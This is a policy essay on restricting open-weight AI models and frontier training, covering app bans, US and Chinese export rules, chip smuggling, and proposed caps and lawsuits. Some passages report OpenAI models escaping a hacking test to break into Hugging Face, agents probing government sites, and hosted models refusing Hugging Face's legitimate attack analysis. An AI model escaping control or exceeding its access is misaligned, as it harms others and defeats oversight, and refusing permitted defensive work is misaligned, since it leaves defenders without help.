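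Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, activates about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This makes it much faster to run but barely reduces the memory it needs, which is about 250 GB at half a byte per parameter. A user could run such a model slowly on a desktop computer with enough ordinary memory.

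The table shows who could continue after a ban, assuming that they had downloaded the file or could still find a copy.

| User | 27 billion parameters | One trillion parameters | Who could receive an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a good laptop | Could continue, even offline | Could not run it at a useful speed | Only the user |
| Company with its own GPU servers | Could continue | Could continue if a server is large enough | The company |
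| Company that rents GPUs | Could move to its own computers | Could continue only while a cloud company rents it the GPUs | The cloud company and the customer |
| Customer of a service that runs the model | Would have to download a copy | Would have to rent or buy a server | The service |

Downloading is a minor obstacle. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the smaller file takes about 18 minutes and the larger one about 11 hours. After that, the user no longer needs the developer or the website. But cryptocurrency users need a bank or an informal trader every time they buy or sell, so governments had many chances to intervene.

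A downloaded model goes out of date as newer ones are released. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A company that kept using a banned model for two years would probably fall well behind competitors with newer ones, so most companies would have a commercial reason to switch. Someone who wanted the model for one harmful task would have less reason to switch, because the old copy could still do it.

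### The blocks on DeepSeek's app

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model both as a free app and as a file that anyone could download. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, asked what the company did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

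South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended on 15 February 2025, but people who already had it could keep using it. The app returned to the stores in late April after DeepSeek made changes. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it in Germany.

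None of these measures affected the weights. Within days of R1's release, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their own cloud services, and the American company Perplexity published a version with much of the Chinese censorship removed. People in Italy or South Korea could use these versions without sending any data to China.

This was a reasonable result for the privacy regulators, because they objected to how the company handled data, not to the model. The app blocks depended on the same firms as the removal of VPN apps from Apple's store in China and Russia. They would have been useless against a danger in the model itself, since a user who lost the app could get the same model elsewhere.

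### American proposals

On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The rule also excluded closed models less capable than the best published one, since foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

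On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from importing AI technology developed in China. Violators would have faced the penalties for export violations, which reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual. Read literally, the bill covered anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights. Congress did not pass it.

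The debate returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in capability to the best American ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training on that model's answers, on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that possible responses included sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. According to Lawfare, the administration was also reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

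Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List would have little effect on people who use its models. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a listing restricts exports to the company but does not stop Americans from downloading what it publishes. For example, the department listed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, but Zhipu's GLM-5.2 still topped the rankings of open models in June 2026, and American companies used it. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to get chips, but it evidently did not keep the company's models out of the United States.

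Making American companies liable for hosting the models would probably have more effect, because it would apply to the cloud companies that many users of large models depend on. The president's emergency economic powers, the usual basis for such orders, do not cover informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. He expects orders about services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on a free file.

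The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments, show both the power and the legal weakness of this approach. GitHub removed the program's source code within hours of the announcement in August 2022, although the Treasury later said that Americans could lawfully discuss and publish it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody owned or could change, because they were not anyone's property. Published weights might raise a similar problem, although companies such as Moonshot claim copyright in their models.

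By mid-October 2026 the administration had added no company to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Proposals in Congress focused on the government's own purchases. Two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would forbid federal agencies to use AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or to buy software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

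The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would also cover "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, whether through further training, distillation, compression or merging. This would prevent suppliers from evading the ban by renaming a model, but officials would have to decide what counts as substantial. An American developer might have trained a model partly on text generated by Alibaba's Qwen without recording how much, so contractors would often have to rely on their suppliers' word.

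### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Two House committees investigated how much American companies already depend on Chinese models and published their report on 20 November 2026. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples, so the report does not measure how common such use is. The parts that Bot Mutiny reviewed for *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) contain no allegation that the companies broke the law.

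Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so nobody could have detected this use from payments to China, as bank supervisors can detect the use of cryptocurrency exchanges from payments to them.

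In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the committees' Republican chairmen compared the situation with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. They recalled that a congressional committee had warned about the equipment in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to trace than equipment on a tower, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

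They are probably right about tracing, as the case of Composer 2 shows. The comparison is weaker on cost. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but told the committees it could switch models in most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model usually means changing software and testing the new model's answers, while a rural carrier had to send crews to its towers. DoorDash's estimate may not apply to other companies, and a firm that has trained a Chinese model on years of its own data would have more to lose.

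A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba changes its terms, whereas a carrier with Huawei equipment needs Huawei's parts and updates. Qwen users still depend on Alibaba for better versions. The chairmen wrote that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also call for an American open-weight programme, since they found no American alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. The file-sharing cases suggest that restrictions work better when people have a convenient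 legal alternative.

If Congress adopted the purchasing rules, most private companies could still use Chinese models. Zhou expects the rules would somewhat discourage their use by companies that sell to the government or work in regulated industries, because keeping two versions of a product is expensive, as American software makers found under the export controls of the 1990s.

### Whether a ban would stop the people who matter

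Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that an American ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers", because weights spread around the world within minutes of publication and bad actors abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy (2026) quotes and rejects this argument in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to ban only those open models that fail a safety review. The administration has a voluntary review for the most capable models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and he wants it to include them. People would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American order can reach. The model would go underground, and ordinary companies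 and users would avoid it. He adds that countries have banned guns and copyright infringement despite the argument that "only outlaws will have guns."

MacCarthy and Peng largely agree about who would obey a ban. Airbnb or a university, for example, would not download a banned model from a BitTorrent link. They disagree mainly about how much this would achieve, which depends on the danger the ban is meant to prevent. MacCarthy is worried partly about ordinary use, such as an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems while carrying out a harmless instruction. If most such accidents happen at law-abiding companies, a ban that only they obey would prevent most of them. Peng is worried about deliberate attackers, a few of whom could do a great deal of harm even if everyone else obeyed the ban.

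The House report gives an example of such an attacker. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Breaking into a bank was already a serious crime, so a law against having the model would have added little deterrence. The law might have made the model harder to get, but only for someone who had not yet downloaded it.

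The history of file-sharing supports MacCarthy's view of ordinary users, since the broader British blocks moved some pirates to paid services. The history of encryption also supports it, since few people went to the trouble of installing PGP in the 1990s. Companies have more to lose than film pirates, because regulators can inspect them and former employees can report them.

The same cases give less support to his claim that bad actors would struggle to get a banned model. People willing to make an effort had plenty of ways around the blocks and export controls. Someone needs to find a copy of a model only once, and a model that fits on a laptop runs without Amazon or Google. Peng is therefore right about small models.

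MacCarthy's argument is stronger for a trillion-parameter model, since few criminals own a server with eight GPUs. But a cloud company that rents out GPUs does not normally look at what its customers run, for privacy and security reasons. It would have to rely on what customers declared, or look for signs of a model that they had altered and renamed. Nigerian banks had a similar problem recognising payments for cryptocurrency. Criminals could also use stolen accounts or rent GPUs in a country that had not banned the model. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and customers beyond the reach of American law are the real obstacle, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American and Chinese governments already work together against online child abuse networks.

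A ban would also take the model away from people who use it for defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, cites this as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models outright.

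This is one incident, and defenders could be helped in other ways. A provider could approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or a ban could exempt them, as the China FIREWALL Act would. An exemption for security research would keep some of the benefit, but one that took weeks to get would not have helped Hugging Face that day, and small companies without a security team would probably never apply. Defenders could also use American open models if the ban didn't cover them, although Hugging Face evidently thought GLM-5.2 was its best available choice.

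### Preventing the next release

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model, often quickly and cheaply, so conditions on its use offer little protection. The most promising time to act is therefore before publication.

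The encryption controls of the 1990s gained time in a similar way, because they applied to the few companies that made most software. The strongest open-weight models also come from a few companies, but most of those companies are Chinese, so the American government cannot simply order them to stop.

The US government can try to limit what Chinese laboratories learn from American models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Stout. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could easily look like ordinary use. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new defences that it said had cut the reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%, as Zhou describes. Anthropic warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other providers did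 the same.

Even a complete stop to distillation might only slow Chinese developers down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would benefit from restrictions on its open rivals, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important.

The Chinese government is in a much better position to prevent releases because the developers are on its territory. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. At a meeting in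 May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic open models, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive ones.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's praise of open source that July, since Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

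A draft published on 16 October would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited or restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would bar companies from exporting large models trained on the most sensitive national data, or AI agents that serve defence and core government functions. Models trained on a broader class of "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported.

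The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website, app or API, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The American directive of June 2026, by contrast, treated access to a hosted model as an export. China's distinction is easier to defend in practice because a developer can shut off a hosted service later but cannot take back a downloaded file.

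The Chinese rules are unlikely to end open releases soon. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish and license models abroad. Chinese companies have used free models to win customers overseas, and the government wants the influence this brings. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. If the final rules follow the draft, officials will be able to refuse a release, even if they seldom do.

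Developers can also set limits themselves. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires one approval for offering a model online and another for publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes the policy as setting conditions on future releases. DeepSeek can change the policy at any time.

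Comparing a model with what people can already download is a sensible way to estimate how much harm its release would add, but the baseline rises with each more dangerous release. If several developers each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the strongest one available, every release could pass the test. After ten such releases, the public would have a model that none of the developers would have published at the start. Past releases, including any that a government failed to prevent, would make the next one easier to justify.

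If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, companies elsewhere might also take their customers, just as German and Irish companies sold strong encryption when American ones could not. Reflection AI's Beam is one possible replacement, and MacCarthy reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of a version of its Muse Spark model. Training such models costs far more than writing an encryption program did, so there would be fewer replacements and they would take longer to appear.

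### Banning a use

The European Union has banned some uses of AI without banning the models behind them. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July.

Banning a use avoids the problem of recognising altered models. An app that undresses people in photographs is illegal whichever model it runs on. Companies can still use image models to edit adverts or design furniture. Copyright law treated file-sharing the same way.

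The people who sell these apps depend on app stores, search engines, advertising and payment firms to find customers and collect payment, and European regulators can reach all of these. Sellers can move to a new web address or a country outside the EU, as pirate sites did, but they lose some customers each time. A person who has to find an image model, install it and learn to use it is much less likely to make a fake nude on impulse than one who can tap a button in an app. The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December, so there is no evidence yet of how many apps will close or how many users will look for another one.

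Punishing misuse suits harms that are visible and that each affect few people. The victim of a fake image may see it and report it, which gives the police somewhere to start. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and a further ban on using AI for them would apply only after someone had tried. For these dangers, governments have more reason to stop a model's publication than to punish its misuse. Punishment also doesn't reach someone who runs an image model at home and keeps the pictures private, because no company handles the request and nobody else sees the result.

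## Restricting the training of frontier models

Governments could stop developers from training new frontier models (the most capable at a given time), although they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips that only a few companies can do it, and those chips come from a handful of suppliers. No country has banned frontier training. The closest precedent is the United States' effort since 2022 to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers.

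### What a frontier training run needs

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, but developers seldom publish the figures.

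Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, has become the standard unit for comparing AI hardware. It can do almost 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that during training. A training run as large as Grok 4's would therefore need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. According to Epoch AI, no single site had that much computing power until February 2025, when the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

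Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. This figure counts the cost of the hardware only for the part of its working life that the run uses up. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as about a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The largest run draws more than 100 megawatts, or a tenth of a gigawatt, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*.

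About five American developers have the chips and staff to train a frontier model: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft could probably join them. Several Chinese companies train strong models with much less hardware.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

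Large data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to find them. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

### Chip controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how successive governments have tightened and loosened them.

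| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and BIS normally refuses one. |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the new system. |
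| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

The January 2026 change loosened the rules, since BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. But sellers had to meet strict conditions. For example, the Federal Register text capped shipments of a chip to China at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

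Confusion over licence requirements after May 2025 may have given Chinese companies another way to get advanced Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) reports that they may have bought chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said in May 2026 that such sales had needed a licence since 2023. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved.

### Smuggling

The best estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative reporting suggest that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were smuggled in by the end of 2025. Because many shipments go undetected, Epoch estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

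Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is large, but doesn't establish the amount. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale at the end of 2024, a figure that CNAS called patchy and probably unreliable.

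Some of the chips go to buyers with links to the state. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Their suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. At about $30,000 each, the chips are worth smuggling in small batches.

China still probably has far less computing power than it would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. American suppliers had sold about 20 million worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch's newsletter *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Only part of the gap is due to the controls, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined,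 so they could not have bought as many chips anyway.

Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

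Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of American ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models had achieved six to seven months earlier. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that controls can gain time but no longer determine which country leads. That seems right about the past few years, but Chinese developers were also distilling American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes this as a way of undercutting the chip controls. American developers have since made distillation harder.

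### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and control them over the internet without importing them. About 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents that American suppliers had sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent, according to the Epoch newsletter.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls in this way, according to BIS (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

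"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 52 years on that many chips.

The limit applies to the total across data centres that operators have linked to share work. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have stayed below the limit at each of 200 linked sites and still trained a large model. The company could still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected sites, which would be useful for experiments or for running finished models but not for one large training run.

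Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Their chips are already in place, but they will need American permission to buy newer ones, which gives BIS influence over operators in countries where it has no police or inspectors. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

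The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the first signs of the effect. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Stronger defences against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

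These forecasts come from unnamed people and describe delays rather than an end to training. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If so, a shortage of chips has pushed the company to use them more efficiently.

### Proposals for a halt or a cap

The chip controls try to keep one country's developers behind. Other proposals would stop everyone.

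In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

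The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty a month later. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Countries would track chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to keep them in a registered facility, where inspectors could check their use. The treaty would also prohibit research that makes training much more efficient.

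On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The lawsuit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. It also alleges that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance and quotes their executives on the danger. A court could enforce an order with fines for contempt without waiting for Congress or a treaty. But it would have to decide what counts as developing superintelligence,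 which is much harder than measuring FLOP, and the order would bind only the companies in the case. By 13 November no court had ruled on the claims.

Some states are seeking narrower court orders. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

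OpenAI has also chosen to pause training of its latest models, in July 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again in September after agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards. These pauses show that a developer can stop quickly, but OpenAI alone decided when to start again. A joint pause also carries a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development.

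### Falling costs and hidden runs

A cap on the FLOP used in training gives inspectors something to measure, but the right limit changes over time. Only one model in Epoch AI's data had passed 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold that once covered only the leading developer would soon cover much of the industry. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could repeat a run the size of GPT-4's 23 times a month. GPT-4 had been the leading model less than three years earlier.

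Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the draft treaty's cap in less than six years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, and the treaty's limits on research are meant to slow the improvement. But a better training method can be a page of mathematics, which is harder for inspectors to control than chips they can count. The American government had great trouble keeping that kind of knowledge inside the country in the 1990s.

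A lower cap covers more models but is harder to enforce. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach two possible caps, assuming each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
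| 10,000 H100s | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 160,000 H100s | 220 megawatts | 4 hours | 18 days |

Under the higher cap, inspectors would mainly have to watch very large sites, which satellites and power companies can find. But a site that uses only as much electricity as a factory could exceed the lower cap in a few days, so the draft treaty has to require tracking of nearly every chip.

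Tracking chips would start with a serious gap, since Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled into China is enough for four simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. These chips are spread among many buyers, so using them together would be hard, but a government might be able to collect them. Newer chips could transmit their location or use to inspectors, which would help with future sales but not with the chips already missing.

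Developers could also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a study of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would still use about 800 megawatts, so splitting a run that large wouldn't hide it, though splitting a much smaller one might.

Even if inspectors can see a site, they may not be able to tell what it is used for. Most AI computing power probably goes to work other than frontier development, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were being used for a forbidden training run or for lawful work, such as answering customers' questions. They could check the machines' records or the amount of data moving between chips, which is usually much greater in training, but only if companies let them in.

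### Moving abroad and breaking an agreement

If one country halted training, developers could go elsewhere. The largest sites would take one to two years to replace, and the United States could block exports of advanced chips, but developers can also rent chips that are already abroad. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a report linked from The Business Times' article. The rule's exception for American companies would make renting abroad easier, so a halt in the United States would also have to cover American companies' training abroad.

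Chinese developers would still be free to continue. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (Condon). An equal cap on both countries would set the United States back more, since it would give up its advantage in chips. China would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres under such a cap.

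Supporters of a treaty reply that a race is worth winning only if the winner can control the result. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, each country would want the others to stop and would gain nothing by cheating. This deters cheating only if leaders on both sides believe it, but Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. A leader who sees a small risk of disaster and a large military advantage has a strong reason to cheat.

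The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, so they could limit China's training for some time without an agreement, but they could not stop it. China probably had 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 12 times as many as a run the size of Grok 4's would need.

### What Bitcoin mining can and cannot show

The closest precedent is China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, which also targeted large, energy-intensive computing sites. Officials could find the mines by their electricity use, but many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and others hid or later returned. Frontier developers could use some of the same tactics, as chip smugglers already have.

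Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to relocate than frontier training, though. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can move a few thousand to any place with cheap power, or divide them among several warehouses, and still earn about as much. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and a large team of specialists. Miners also need no customers, whereas a developer that has to recover billions of dollars must sell a product, which attracts attention. A secret military programme would not have to sell anything.

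When some cryptocurrency miners stop, others soon replace the lost capacity, but no automatic mechanism does this for AI training. If Anthropic stopped training models, its rivals would gain customers and money for more chips, but they would still have to build the data centers.

Small enforcement failures matter much more for a ban on training than for a ban on cryptocurrency mining. The Chinese government can tolerate some hidden mines because each earns only its own share of the coins, but one hidden training run could produce a complete model, which its owner could copy to any number of computers.
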